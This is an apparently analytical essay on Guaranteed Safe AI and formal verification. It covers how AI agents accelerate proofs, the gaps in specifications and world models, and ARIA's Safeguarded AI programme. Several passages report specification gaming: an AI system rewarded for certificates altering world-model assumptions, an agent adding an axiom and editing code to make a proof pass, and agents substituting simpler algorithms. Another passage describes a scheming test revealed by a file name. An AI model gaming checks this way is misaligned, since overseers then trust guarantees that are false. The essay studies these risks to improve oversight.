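Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, uses Fermat's Last Theorem to show how little this leaves for people to check. The theorem is short, but its proof runs to hundreds of pages, and few people could check it line by line. If somebody writes both in Lean, the computer checks the proof, and a person only has to check that the Lean version of the theorem means the same as the ordinary one.

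In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. Miranda admitted to not understanding the construction well enough to comment on the mathematics, and took this as a reason to rely more on formal checking, since experts cannot keep up by informally reviewing arguments they are increasingly unable to understand.

### Checking the specification and the world model

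Miranda also warns that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a certificate holds only relative to the world model, so an AI system that cannot prove the right statement might change that model instead.

This could easily happen with the power line that has a 970-megawatt limit. The proof assumes that customers add at most 20 megawatts between decisions, while the controller removes 30. If customers can actually add 35, a line carrying 970 megawatts could reach 975 by the next decision, so the claim that the line stays within its limit is false and can't be proved from accurate assumptions. But an AI system rewarded for producing certificates could write 20 in the world model instead of 35, and the proof would pass even though the line could overheat.

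Someone who knew the grid could find this error by comparing one number with the operator's records. A similar error would be much harder to find in a model of the whole economy. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, but the assumptions behind a guarantee for a general AI system would include the entire world model. Miranda's division of labour leaves people with little work only if the statement, its definitions and its assumptions are short.

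Suppose, again with invented figures, that a world model has a million lines and an expert can audit 200 lines a day. The audit would take one expert 5,000 working days, or a team of 100 experts 50 days. That would fit into a six-month window, but only if the experts already knew the modelling language when the window opened. They would also have to read carefully, and Miranda's colleagues worry that people who use AI assistants skim what the assistants produce and become confident about results they can't explain.

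The experts could use AI reviewers to go faster, but those reviewers may miss the same errors as the AI systems that wrote the model. Three reviewers that each miss an error 10% of the time will all miss it one time in 1,000 if their mistakes are independent, but one time in ten if they are copies of one system that always make the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues consider this kind of shared error one of the main dangers of automated safety research. Someone who treats the results as independent can end up far too confident, even if each result is sound.

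They also expect AI errors to be harder for people to find than human errors. Training rewards AI systems for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that survive tend to be the ones that people miss. AI systems also make mistakes that no human would. For example, an AI researcher might test another system for scheming and put the test in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the other system that it was being tested. A human reviewer might not think to look at the file name.

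Science usually recovers from bad judgement by trying again. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, but physicists abandoned the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't rely on this process, because a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous AI system before anyone noticed the mistake. Their argument applies much less to a grid model, which engineers can compare with years of measurements before putting an AI system in charge.

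Specifications have a similar problem. A commenter on *Provably Safe AI* who had a background in cryptography wrote that cryptographers often prove a system secure and later discover that the proof, or the definition of security, was wrong, even after decades of work on concepts that seem much simpler than the safety of an AI system. Omohundro thought people could leave the deepest philosophical questions for later and start by formalising things like voting rules and prediction markets. The commenter considered that feasible but too modest to deal with threats such as AI-designed bioweapons.

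Carlsmith suggests that automated researchers could begin with experimental work that people can check, and use it to improve the methods for checking everything else. For GS AI, they could plant known errors in thousands of world models and measure which review methods find them. If reviewers with AI help found nearly all of the planted errors, people would have some reason to trust them with a new model. Bowkis and colleagues are more doubtful, because reviewers who do well on errors that people already understand might do badly on others. The experiments would also take some of the available time.

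Specifications and world models are slow to produce because they need information and agreement that AI can't easily provide, and because people have to check the results themselves. Proofs need none of this, so AI could speed up work on them much more.

### Whether companies would spend the labour

All these calculations assume that somebody assigns the automated researchers to verification. Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, argues that it is crucial to direct the labour of the most advanced AI systems towards safety. But he thinks developers could easily fail to invest enough computing power, money and staff, or allow enough time, and says he has no clever solution.

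The amount of computing power a company provides could greatly affect whether the work is finished in time. Suppose speeding up proofs by a factor of 30 requires a certain amount of computing power, and the speed-up is proportional to how much of it the company provides. With half as much, the eight years of fast work take 6.4 months, which misses a six-month window even if all the slow work is finished. With a tenth as much, they take 32 months. If companies won't pay for the computers, proofs are no longer fast work, and those that people write in advance save much more than the three months they saved in the original example.

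A race between AI companies would make it harder for a company to spend its automated researchers' time on verification, because they could use that time to make its next model more capable. In *Where does the race to automate AI research end*, Lermen argues that automation will speed up capabilities more than alignment, and that the result could be a failure from which nobody can recover.

A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests that capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people work on automating alignment. By the commenter's reasoning, companies can measure progress in capabilities by their revenue, and in the longer run by how many chips and how much electricity the world produces. They can also try again after a failure. Progress in alignment depends on human judgement, which may be wrong, and some failures are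 permanent.

This doesn't apply to writing proofs, because the checker gives a clear result that developers can use for training. Companies also have commercial reasons to improve automated proof writing, since the same skill helps them write reliable software. They will probably build good automated provers whether or not they care about GS AI. They have less reason to build an accurate model of how their own products could cause a catastrophe.

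They may have even less reason to use one. Omohundro thinks an AI system that can't prove its plan meets the safety requirements should not act in a dangerous setting. Another commenter on *Provably Safe AI* replied that applying this rule to every potentially dangerous use would almost certainly be "cripplingly uncompetitive", even after a massive effort to improve verification. Both could be right. A company that adopted the rule alone would lose business to companies that hadn't, so it would probably need a law or an agreement that covered its rivals too.

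A rule that imposed the wait Amodei proposes could also let a company use its newest model for verification during that time without giving up any capabilities research. In the example, however, the proofs would still take a week too long.

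## How fast AI can do verification work today

The factor of 30 in that example was invented, but AI has now written enough large proofs to give a rough measurement of the real factor, at least for software. The measurement starts from the effort the same work took when people did it by hand.

### Two proofs from before AI

seL4, the operating-system core that protected the HACMS vehicles, has about 8,700 lines of C code. Its developers finished the main proof in 2009, after writing about 200,000 lines of proof and spending about 20 person-years. That is roughly half a working day for every line of code. The project was large enough for the engineers to get good at the work, but according to ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), they still spent about ten times as long on proving as on designing and implementing the system.

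CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into machine code, took about 100,000 lines and six person-years. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) explains that formal verification stayed mostly in research projects because proofs took so much labour to write. It was uncommon even among engineers who build medical devices and aircraft.

### From competition problems to the Riemann hypothesis

Ammann's defense of GS AI, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, cited miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems in formal mathematics, as its evidence of rapid progress. AI's success rate on miniF2F had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. Progress since then appears to have been faster on PutnamBench, which contains formal versions of problems from a difficult undergraduate competition. In the summer of 2025, the best AI provers solved less than 2% of PutnamBench. By May 2026, an agent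 called Aleph had solved 668 of the 672 problems, according to its developer, Logical Intelligence (2026).

AI then moved on to problems that no person had solved. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that the proof was in Lean the next day.

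On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the non-profit that develops Lean ran the proof through its checker and declared "full confidence" in it a day later. A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions with his own computer checks. The second proof was less than half a percent of the length of the first, so line count is a poor measure of how much work a theorem requires.

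*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison between people with and without AI. It describes a mathematician who worked with an AI agent to formalize the full Prime Number Theorem in Lean in three weeks. The previous version had taken dozens of contributors more than a year.

GS AI needs definitions as well as proofs, and AI has made some progress in writing them. The start-up Axiom Math used AI agents to translate the Stacks Project, a reference work of roughly 7,654 pages on algebra and geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, reports that the company had doubted whether agents could keep so many connected definitions consistent. A large world model would pose the same difficulty. But mathematicians had already spent two decades carefully writing the Stacks Project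 in ordinary language, and there is no comparable text on how an AI system affects the economy.

### Benchmarks for verified software

Verifying software is closer to GS AI than proving theorems in pure mathematics is, because it involves a system that somebody built for a purpose. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that training AI to verify code is significantly harder than training it to prove theorems. The rules of mathematics have been settled for centuries, but somebody has to specify how each application should behave.

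Scores on the easier benchmarks are nevertheless close to the maximum. Logical Intelligence reports 100% for Aleph on Verina, which tests verified code generation, and 94% on VeriSoftBench, which uses real software. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) points out that similar benchmarks for the proof language Coq, now called Rocq, consist almost entirely of programs that do one thing at a time. They leave out programs whose parts run simultaneously and share memory, which are among the hardest to verify and are common in operating systems.

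Larger tasks are also harder. In *Vero* (2026), agents had to complete whole repositories of verified software, writing either the proofs alone or both the code and the proofs. They fully succeeded in 82 of 344 runs, or 24%. Some runs failed because Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 were still writing proofs when the time limit expired. The same models would probably score higher with another day, and stronger models have appeared since.

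A proof adds work to a programming task, but proportionally much less than it did for seL4. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tests AI on fixing real software problems and proving properties of the result. An agent without the formal steps read about 200,000 tokens (pieces of text) per task, while an agent that did the whole job, from finding the faulty code to proving the repair, read about 438,000. Verification roughly doubled the reading, whereas the seL4 engineers found that it multiplied their working time by about ten.

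### An operating system in 102 days

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified the complete kernel of xv6, a small Unix-like operating system that MIT uses for teaching. It has 6,657 lines of code and was not written with verification in mind. It also runs on several processor cores at once, a kind of difficulty that the benchmarks leave out.

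The two researchers directed many copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In 102 days, including the time it took to invent a new proof framework, they produced a finished theorem and 1.6 million lines of Rocq. The agents worked for a total of 2,153 hours. The subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not including servers.

The theorem implies, for example, that if a user types "echo hello world", the computer can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors in response. This is true whatever order the cores act in, and it continues to hold after power cuts. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the computer will print anything, or that one program can't spy on another. While proving it, the researchers found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel.

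If both researchers worked full time on all 102 days, they spent about 15 minutes on each line of code. seL4 took half a working day per line, about 16 times as long. AI doesn't account for all of the difference, because proof tools improved a great deal between 2009 and 2026, and the two projects proved different things. Kaashoek and Zeldovich are also experts who knew what a good kernel proof should look like.

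A smaller project allows a closer comparison of verification with and without AI. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, verified the Move programming language's "borrow checker", which stops programs from misusing references to data. According to a June talk from Lean (2026), this took 27 working days with Claude, against an estimated five to six months without AI, which implies a speed-up of four to five times. Claude repaired broken proofs and handled the routine cases, while Sergey supplied the new proof strategies.

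The same talk called the plan to verify Signal a "moonshot" and warned that something so large would be "too slow and painful" without faster tools. By November, Google DeepMind had verified Signal's encryption library with a system called AlphaProof Code. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that the team verified the compiled program that a processor runs, not the more readable source code. Agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the protocol's mathematics and another 5.3 million to show that the program's instructions match it.

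| Project | Program | Lines of proof | Human effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | Operating-system kernel, 8,700 lines | 200,000 | 20 person-years |
| CompCert | C compiler | 100,000 | 6 person-years |
| Move borrow checker (2026) | Safety check in a programming language | 39,000 | 27 working days |
| xv6 (2026) | Operating-system kernel, 6,657 lines | 1.6 million | Two researchers, 102 days |
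| Signal library (2026) | Compiled encryption software | 6.5 million | Not reported |

The xv6 proof has about 240 lines for each line of code, ten times as many as seL4's. Part of the reason is that Kaashoek and Zeldovich had their agents spell out many of the arguments, which made the proof longer but faster to check. Human proof engineers prefer to avoid this tedious work by using short commands that make the computer search for an argument, but the searches take time whenever the proof is rechecked.

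Agents also make proofs easier to maintain. Every change to xv6 alters the compiled program and breaks proofs throughout the project. The researchers doubt human engineers would have been willing to fix them each time, but an agent could do it within several hours. This would matter for a GS AI controller that has to pass verification again after every update.

AI is starting to speed up hardware verification too. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person directed multiple AI agents to design a chip, prove a theorem about it and submit it for manufacture, working evenings and weekends for a few weeks. He had spent fifteen years building formal reasoning systems, so an ordinary engineer could not yet expect to do the same.

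### Irving's forecast for 2027

In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving predicted that by the end of 2027 there would be proofs that the compilers clang and gcc are correct, that Linux has no memory errors, and that one entire chip is correct. He gave each of these a probability above 80%, with a caveat about specifications written by AI.

The xv6 figures give a rough idea of what the Linux prediction would require. Linux has about 40 million lines of code, some 6,000 times as many as xv6, so verifying it at the same rate would take about 13 million hours of agent time, or 1,500 agents running continuously for a year. A large AI company could afford that. But at the same rate of human involvement, the work would also take more than 5,000 person-years, so Irving's prediction depends on agents needing far less supervision than they did for xv6. The Linux job is also easier than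 this comparison suggests, because it only requires proving the absence of memory errors, which is a much weaker requirement than proving that every part of the kernel works correctly.

Irving's targets would also provide only limited evidence about GS AI, because what counts as correct is already defined for them. A memory error is the same kind of mistake in any program, and a published standard for the C language defines what a compiler should do. The predictions could all come true without any AI system having to work out what "safe" should mean in a new setting.

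### Specifications have become the main job

As proofs get easier to produce, people spend more of their time deciding what to prove. According to Tom's Hardware, the DeepMind researchers wrote that "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications".

Kaashoek and Zeldovich had a similar experience. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. They found that current agents are good at finishing a proof but "not at all good" at choosing the right abstractions. In the file system, for example, an agent tried to describe every operation in terms of the individual blocks of data on the disk, and the specifications became so long and fragile that it couldn't finish the proofs. It completed them after the researchers made it introduce the ideas of a file, a directory and a directory tree.

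When the researchers hadn't fully understood a problem, agents sometimes spent days adding definitions and lemmas without getting closer to a result. The researchers then threw the work away and wrote more precise instructions. Three parts of the kernel took three attempts each. Even when the approach was sound, strengthening a specification was slow because each change affected many other files. Each round of revision for the "hello world" theorem took about an hour and usually revealed only one problem.

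AI did help with some of this. One agent spent two days redesigning a difficult set of proofs and kept finding new faults in its design. The researchers then had two other agents review the plan, which took about ten exchanges over a few hours. After that, the first agent finished the proofs in roughly two hours. The researchers also asked agents to try proving rough specifications, expecting the proofs to fail, because the point of failure showed them what they had overlooked. It is encouraging that quick reviews and proof attempts sped up the slower work of design and specification, although nobody measured how much time they saved.

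Agents can also make a specification worse. While trying to prove one function correct, an agent failed to notice a bug, changed the xv6 code and added an axiom, which is an assumption the checker accepts without proof. This is a real case of the danger in the power-line example. The project's automatic checks list every axiom that the main theorem depends on, so an added axiom is easy to catch.

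The researchers nearly missed a subtler problem. They thought they had proved that the file system would survive a crash, but the theorem assumed that the computer started with a fresh copy of the original disk after every reboot, so it proved nothing about files that were on the disk when the power failed. An agent had recorded this in a long design document that the researchers hadn't read in full, and they learned of it only when they asked whether all the projects were finished. They then had to prove the property they had intended. Two of the world's leading experts on operating systems could easily have missed an empty guarantee about a kernel of under 7,000 lines, which is worrying for anyone who hopes to audit a model of the whole economy.

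Other projects have produced proofs that were valid but incomplete. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports on security software that AI agents wrote and verified in SPARK, a programming language designed for proofs. One encoder worked for only one of the settings it was supposed to support, and another component mixed up the order of values when deriving a secret key. Both passed every proof because nobody had specified the properties they violated. The developers needed ordinary tests, trials with other software and human review to find such faults. The unverified file parser in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* was a similar gap.

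An agent can satisfy a specification in a way that its writers didn't intend. *Vero* reports five cases in which an agent replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler one of its own that met every stated requirement. Whether that is a clever solution or a failure depends on whether the original algorithm had an advantage, such as speed, that the specification left out.

### Where specifications already exist

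For some software, most of the specification is already available. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how the company turns a published encryption standard into a formal specification and then proves that its code matches it. One of the people working on it says in the Lean talk, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." De Moura also suggests using a slow program that is obviously correct as the specification for a fast one. AI can then write the fast version and prove that the two always give the same answer.

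Neither method would help much with an AI system that acts throughout the economy. There is no published standard for it to meet, and no slow but obviously safe version to compare it with.

Even ordinary industrial software can lack a usable specification. *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase* (Li, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to introduce verification tools at the defence company BAE Systems. The safety-critical software had no documented requirements for individual functions and few models of how its components behaved. Writing the missing models would have taken too much manual work, and the engineers were reluctant to learn new languages for stating requirements. The team was testing conventional tools, whereas today's AI agents could draft much of what was missing. But an agent that worked out the requirements from the code might treat bugs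 as intended behaviour, so the engineers would still have to say what they had meant the code to do.

Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research calls this step "intent formalization" and, in the title of his March 2026 paper, describes it as a grand challenge for reliable coding with AI agents. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for ARIA's programme, Ammann similarly expects that as proofs grow, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. The document plans research on tools to help people write and audit both, but gives no measurements of how much faster the tools make that work.

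### World models of machines and of everything else

The xv6 proof also has a world model, but it covers only a computer. It describes processor cores, memory, disks and power failures in great detail. Much of it comes from the official formal model of RISC-V, a widely used processor design, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich added the rest. For Signal, DeepMind's agents wrote the first definitions of how Arm processors and Linux processes behave. AI can therefore write at least some kinds of world model, but neither project reports how long people would have taken to write the same definitions.

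These models are useful test cases because their subject is so well documented, but they still contained mistakes. The official RISC-V model allowed one processor core to restore an entry in a memory table after another core had deleted it. The researchers discovered this when they couldn't complete part of their proof. Later, when they moved the project from Rocq to Lean, an agent found that the tool that translates the model misinterpreted "and" and "or".

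Proofs are good at exposing the first kind of error, where the model allows bad behaviour that the real machine should not have. They can't expose an error that makes the model safer than the real machine, because the proof still succeeds. The only way to find such an error is to compare the model with the real machine. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran short test programs on an emulator, a physical circuit board and a simulated processor, and checked that the model allowed every result they saw.

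Such tests are quick because a processor can run the same program thousands of times, starting afresh each time. A power company can't create storms to test whether its grid model accounts for them. It has to rely on past records, small experiments and waiting. AI can make the work much faster only for the records, in which the most important kinds of failure are also the rarest.

Proofs about physical systems may also take longer. Ammann's plan warns that it may not be feasible to find an ordinary proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. It proposes "neural certificates" instead. One familiar form of certificate is a quantity, rather like energy, that always falls as the system returns to a stable state. AI would search for a suitable quantity, and, as with a proof certificate, a small trusted program would check the result. But success at verifying software doesn't show how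 quickly AI will find certificates for a whole grid, and the plan leaves open how quickly these methods can spread from cybersecurity to other fields.

### Which steps have measured speed-ups

The results so far are very uneven across the steps that GS AI requires:

| Step | Evidence | Measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Writing proofs about software | Move borrow checker and xv6 | About 4 to 16 times for whole projects |
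| Repairing proofs after a change | xv6, within several hours | No human baseline |
| Writing software specifications | Some help from agents that review designs | None |
| Modelling computers | Agents drafted a model of Arm processors | None |
| Modelling physical or social systems | Plans and prototypes | None |
| Agreeing on acceptable risks | None | None |

The figures in the first row cover whole projects, including the time people spent on specifications, so AI must have sped up the proofs themselves by more. A 30-fold speedup in proof writing is therefore plausible for software. If the whole-project figures applied to the eight years of fast work in the earlier example, that work would take about six months at 16 times human speed and nearly two years at four or five times.

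Even much better provers would have a limited effect on projects like DeepMind's. If most of the remaining effort goes into specifications, a machine that wrote every proof instantly would save less than half of it. Further large gains would have to come from the other rows of the table. A useful first experiment would have two similar teams of engineers model the same section of a power grid, one with AI assistance and one without, and compare how long they took and what errors reviewers found.

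## Which research to fund when AI may overtake it

If AI can soon write most proofs, a funder who pays people to write them now may waste the money even if they finish years before the deadline. Timing can therefore make a project worthless in two ways. The project is *late* if its result comes after the deadline, and *redundant* if AI would have produced the same result in time anyway.

One formula covers both. Let P₁ be the chance that the guarantee is ready by the deadline if the project gets its money, and P₀ the chance if it doesn't. With a step payoff, the funding is worth:

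V × (P₁ − P₀)

Funding makes little difference to a project that would almost certainly finish too late even with it, or to one whose results would almost certainly arrive in time without it. It does the most good when early work determines whether automated researchers can finish the rest in time.

In the earlier example, which involved two years of slow work and eight years of proofs, automated researchers starting from nothing needed 15.2 months. They needed 12 months if people had already written all the proofs, and 5.6 months if people had done most of the slow work instead.

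| Window | No early work | All proofs written early | Most slow work done early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| 6 months | Too late | Too late | In time |
| 13 months | Too late | In time | In time |
| 18 months | In time | In time | In time |

Early proofs make a difference only if the window is between 12 and 15.2 months, while early slow work makes a difference for any window between 5.6 and 15.2 months, a range three times as wide. The slow work also takes 1.6 years of human research, compared with eight for the proofs.

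Future AI will make a research project redundant only if someone uses it to do that research. AI companies will probably build good theorem provers anyway, so a project on general proof search has a high risk of becoming redundant. If funders leave the modelling of catastrophes to future AI, it might not get done, because nobody may assign AI to do it.

Being overtaken by AI also reduces a project's value less when its benefits build up over time. If a project delivers a verified firewall at the end of 2027, and AI would otherwise have delivered it at the end of 2029, the project still provides two extra years of protection.

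### ARIA's plan for a gatekeeper

The British research agency ARIA is the best example of a funder facing this problem. It changed the direction of its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme because AI was improving so quickly.

Dalrymple's 2024 plan for the programme centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would keep another AI system within agreed limits. Its developers would start with an existing frontier model and adapt several copies of it:

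- Some copies, limited to roughly human-level ability, would help experts write the world model and the safety specification. People would review every change.
- Another copy would search for proofs.
- A further training process would turn a powerful model, possibly a strongly superhuman one, into a controller that was easy to verify.

If the proof checker accepted a certificate that the controller kept the chance of harm below the agreed limit, the operator could use it.

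Dalrymple divided the work into three strands, each meant to refute a common objection. The first would build tools for writing models and specifications, because critics said nobody could formally specify real-world safety. The second would use machine learning to produce verified controllers, because critics said such controllers could not compete with ordinary AI. The third would apply the results in industry, because critics said nobody would adopt them.

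For the second strand, ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation. Dalrymple wanted most of its ideas kept secret, since a method for making AI reliably meet any specification would also help people who wrote harmful ones. According to the funding page of Ammann's programme, ARIA first funded up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare full proposals.

By its end, the programme was supposed to show a convincing prototype in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid, where full use would be worth billions of pounds. Dalrymple also hoped that if enough scientists came to believe in the approach, rival countries and companies might agree to use the most advanced AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees.

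Dalrymple made a simple game-theoretic model of when the parties would keep to such a deal. In the model, this depends on how long they have to wait before superhuman AI agents are safe to release and how much money the verified systems earn in the meantime. He thought cooperation could become a Nash equilibrium, meaning no party would gain by changing its strategy alone, if the wait was under 15 years and the verified systems yielded more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI.

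Fifteen years from early 2024 is early 2039. Several of the forecasters discussed earlier expect superhuman AI long before then, so the research would have the full 15 years only if the agreement postponed the deadline, as it was meant to. But the plan needed the research to make that agreement possible in the first place.

### Why ARIA stopped an £18 million award

On 28 November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced that the machine-learning award would not go ahead. In the interview, Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected by then. METR's measurements had also exceeded expectations. He was reacting to a trend across four or five models rather than to a single release.

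The decision was quick. Applications were about to close when Dalrymple told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably select none of the teams. He now expected many of the machine-learning capabilities "to come online soon by default", so a group dedicated to building them seemed much less valuable than it had at the start. The technology officer asked why they shouldn't stop immediately. Dalrymple had not realised this was possible, but he agreed, and so did the chief executive.

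Dalrymple thought ordinary commercial progress would deliver much of what ARIA was about to pay for. He didn't think the team would fail or finish too late.

Later events have supported his view of proof search. By May 2026 one agent had solved nearly all of PutnamBench, a benchmark of undergraduate competition problems. Two researchers with ordinary Claude subscriptions then verified an operating-system kernel. An £18 million team starting in early 2026 probably could not have kept ahead of this progress.

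But the award covered more than proof search. The 2024 plan also included AI that could extract models from scientific papers, tables and measurements, a training method that produced easily verified neural networks, and procedures for groups of stakeholders to decide which risks to accept. General-purpose models can probably do much of the extraction by now, although nobody has measured how much time this saves. Companies seem much less likely to develop easily verified neural networks by default, since their customers mostly pay for capability. Dalrymple said only that "many" of the capabilities would arrive, so the cancelled award may have contained a smaller project that was still worth funding.

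### What the money went to instead

In May 2026, Ammann, who had taken over from Dalrymple as programme director, published a new plan. The £18 million went to the first strand, tools meant to let many AI agents write models, specifications and proofs together, and to let a small team of people check the important parts. One component is a database that accepts a new theorem only if it comes with a valid proof. Another is a common mathematical language for systems as different as electronic circuits and epidemics. Ammann compares the most ambitious version to the relational model of 1970, the theory on which most business databases are still based.

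Such tools should become more valuable as AI improves, unlike the cancelled award, which lost value. ARIA plans to give the tools away. In the November interview, Dalrymple expected AI companies to want them as a source of difficult training tasks, such as verifying a firewall. Training on these tasks would make models better at using ARIA's tools.

The tools could become redundant too, since AI agents may soon be able to design a modelling language or a database by themselves. But much of the value of a common language comes from many people using it, and an agent that quickly invented many good languages would not have settled which one everyone should use. People also have to try out an auditing tool before anyone knows whether it helps them find errors. Agreeing on a language and testing tools are both slow, so funding this work seems a reasonable bet.

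ARIA also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy networks, and moved its applications funding to cybersecurity. Dalrymple explained in the interview that if AI will change society sooner, the programme has to make an impact sooner, and "feedback loops in information technology are much faster". He also had a precedent in HACMS, the DARPA programme whose verified helicopter software withstood professional hackers. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, has since become ARIA's chief executive.

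Ammann's programme has given £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android phones. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes one of them, Keystone, whose researchers want to verify the software that AI companies use to serve language models to customers. A flaw in that software could let one customer see another's queries when both share a chip, or cut off everyone who depends on the service. In a June 2026 report, RAND, the American research institute, examined whether formal methods "could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which artificial intelligence runs", in the words of Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026).

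Funded teams work in eight-week sprints, and a separate red team attacks each system they verify. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, which makes ARIA's case for the call, explains that the sprints let teams keep adjusting their ambitions. If a new model can do a team's next six months of work, the team can choose a harder target within weeks. A five-year grant would commit the team to its funder's guess about what AI will be able to do in year four. ARIA is still accepting proposals, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team.

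### Which changes were about lateness

Ammann's second reason for the new plan is that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely to come in time, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead. Verified software protects whoever installs it, even without international agreement.

ARIA's related hope that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available had also failed. A gatekeeper can restrain an AI system only if people have to go through the gatekeeper to use it, and anyone who can download an equally dangerous model can run it without one.

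| Change | Reason | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the £18 million machine-learning award | Frontier models would soon have many of the capabilities anyway | Redundancy |
| Build tools for AI agents | The tools become more useful as AI improves | Redundancy |
| Work in eight-week sprints | Teams can choose harder targets as AI improves | Redundancy |
| Move from physical systems to cybersecurity | The programme needs results sooner | Lateness |
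| Aim for resilience instead of a global agreement | Agreement is less likely to come in time | Lateness |

Research on physical systems is less likely to be redundant than research on cybersecurity, but more likely to come too late. One of ARIA's early teams interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains before building its mathematical models. AI is unlikely to do this kind of work by default, because much of the information is in people's heads and someone has to ask them for it. When ARIA moved to cybersecurity, it reduced the risk of lateness but gave up some of its least redundant work. AI is advancing fastest in verified software, and Google DeepMind and Microsoft are already working on it without ARIA's money.

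If transformative AI is only a few years away, this was probably still the right choice, since a secure firewall protects people as soon as they install it, while a half-finished model of the grid is no help. If it is 15 years away, ARIA may have given up the more important work. The existing supply-chain and energy projects will at least run to their planned end, and ARIA has considered extending a few of the best.

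ARIA's programme is due to end in late 2027. Lifland and colleagues think that a company will probably value its AI researchers above the best human team without AI during the same year. If they are right, ARIA will hand over its tools at about the time automated researchers could start using them at scale, which is excellent timing if the tools are ready and somebody maintains them. If full automation arrives in 2040, Erdil's median forecast, the programme will end more than a decade too early to supply the human groundwork.

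Ammann expects the most important applications to come after the programme has closed, and lists finding people to maintain the tools as an open problem. Ammann also leaves open how far AI-assisted verification will have spread beyond cybersecurity by 2027, and whether that will justify another round of funding. The plan depends on AI agents remaining reasonably easy to steer, and Ammann asks whether it is safe to assume this through 2030.

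### How experts rank the research

A funder without ARIA's expertise might turn to surveys. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They invited 515 people, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Each expert rated only the areas they knew, on a scale from 1 to 5, according to how strongly they agreed with two statements:

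- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- **Tractability:** about $10 million over the next two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

Multiplying the two averages gives a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. Only 76 areas received enough ratings for a score.

| Area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
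|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 1 | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures, including GS AI | 45 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 13.06 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 54 | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 |

Raters disagreed more about the area that includes GS AI than about any other, so its average looks mediocre even though hardly any of them thought it was. The published averages and variances are precise enough to work out how the 12 raters voted. On tractability, five gave it the highest mark, three gave it the lowest, and only two chose the middle. On importance, at least seven gave it the highest mark, while three or four disagreed that it would significantly reduce the risk. A funder would learn more from asking the two camps why they disagree than from the average of 3.33.

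The survey has other weaknesses, most of which O'Brien and colleagues point out. The top ranking is based on the votes of three or four people. Experts may have favoured their own fields. The definition of tractability counts against work that needs more than two years or $10 million, and ARIA's budget alone is several times that amount. The experts also voted before AI's rapid progress in theorem proving later in 2025.

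A deeper problem with the method is that an area's promise score, which multiplies importance by tractability, can rise just as a grant becomes less useful. If experts voted again today, they would probably rate formal verification as more tractable because AI can now do so much of it, and its score would rise. But the same progress makes it more likely that somebody will do the work without the funder's money.

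Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, come closer to dealing with this. Their group, led by RAND and the AI security company Irregular, had 14 experts rate the importance of a list of security projects at a workshop. Seven others estimated how much effort each would take. The researchers then calculated:

Cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

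The last term is a simple correction for redundancy. If three groups are already working on a problem, a fourth gets credit for only a quarter of the result.

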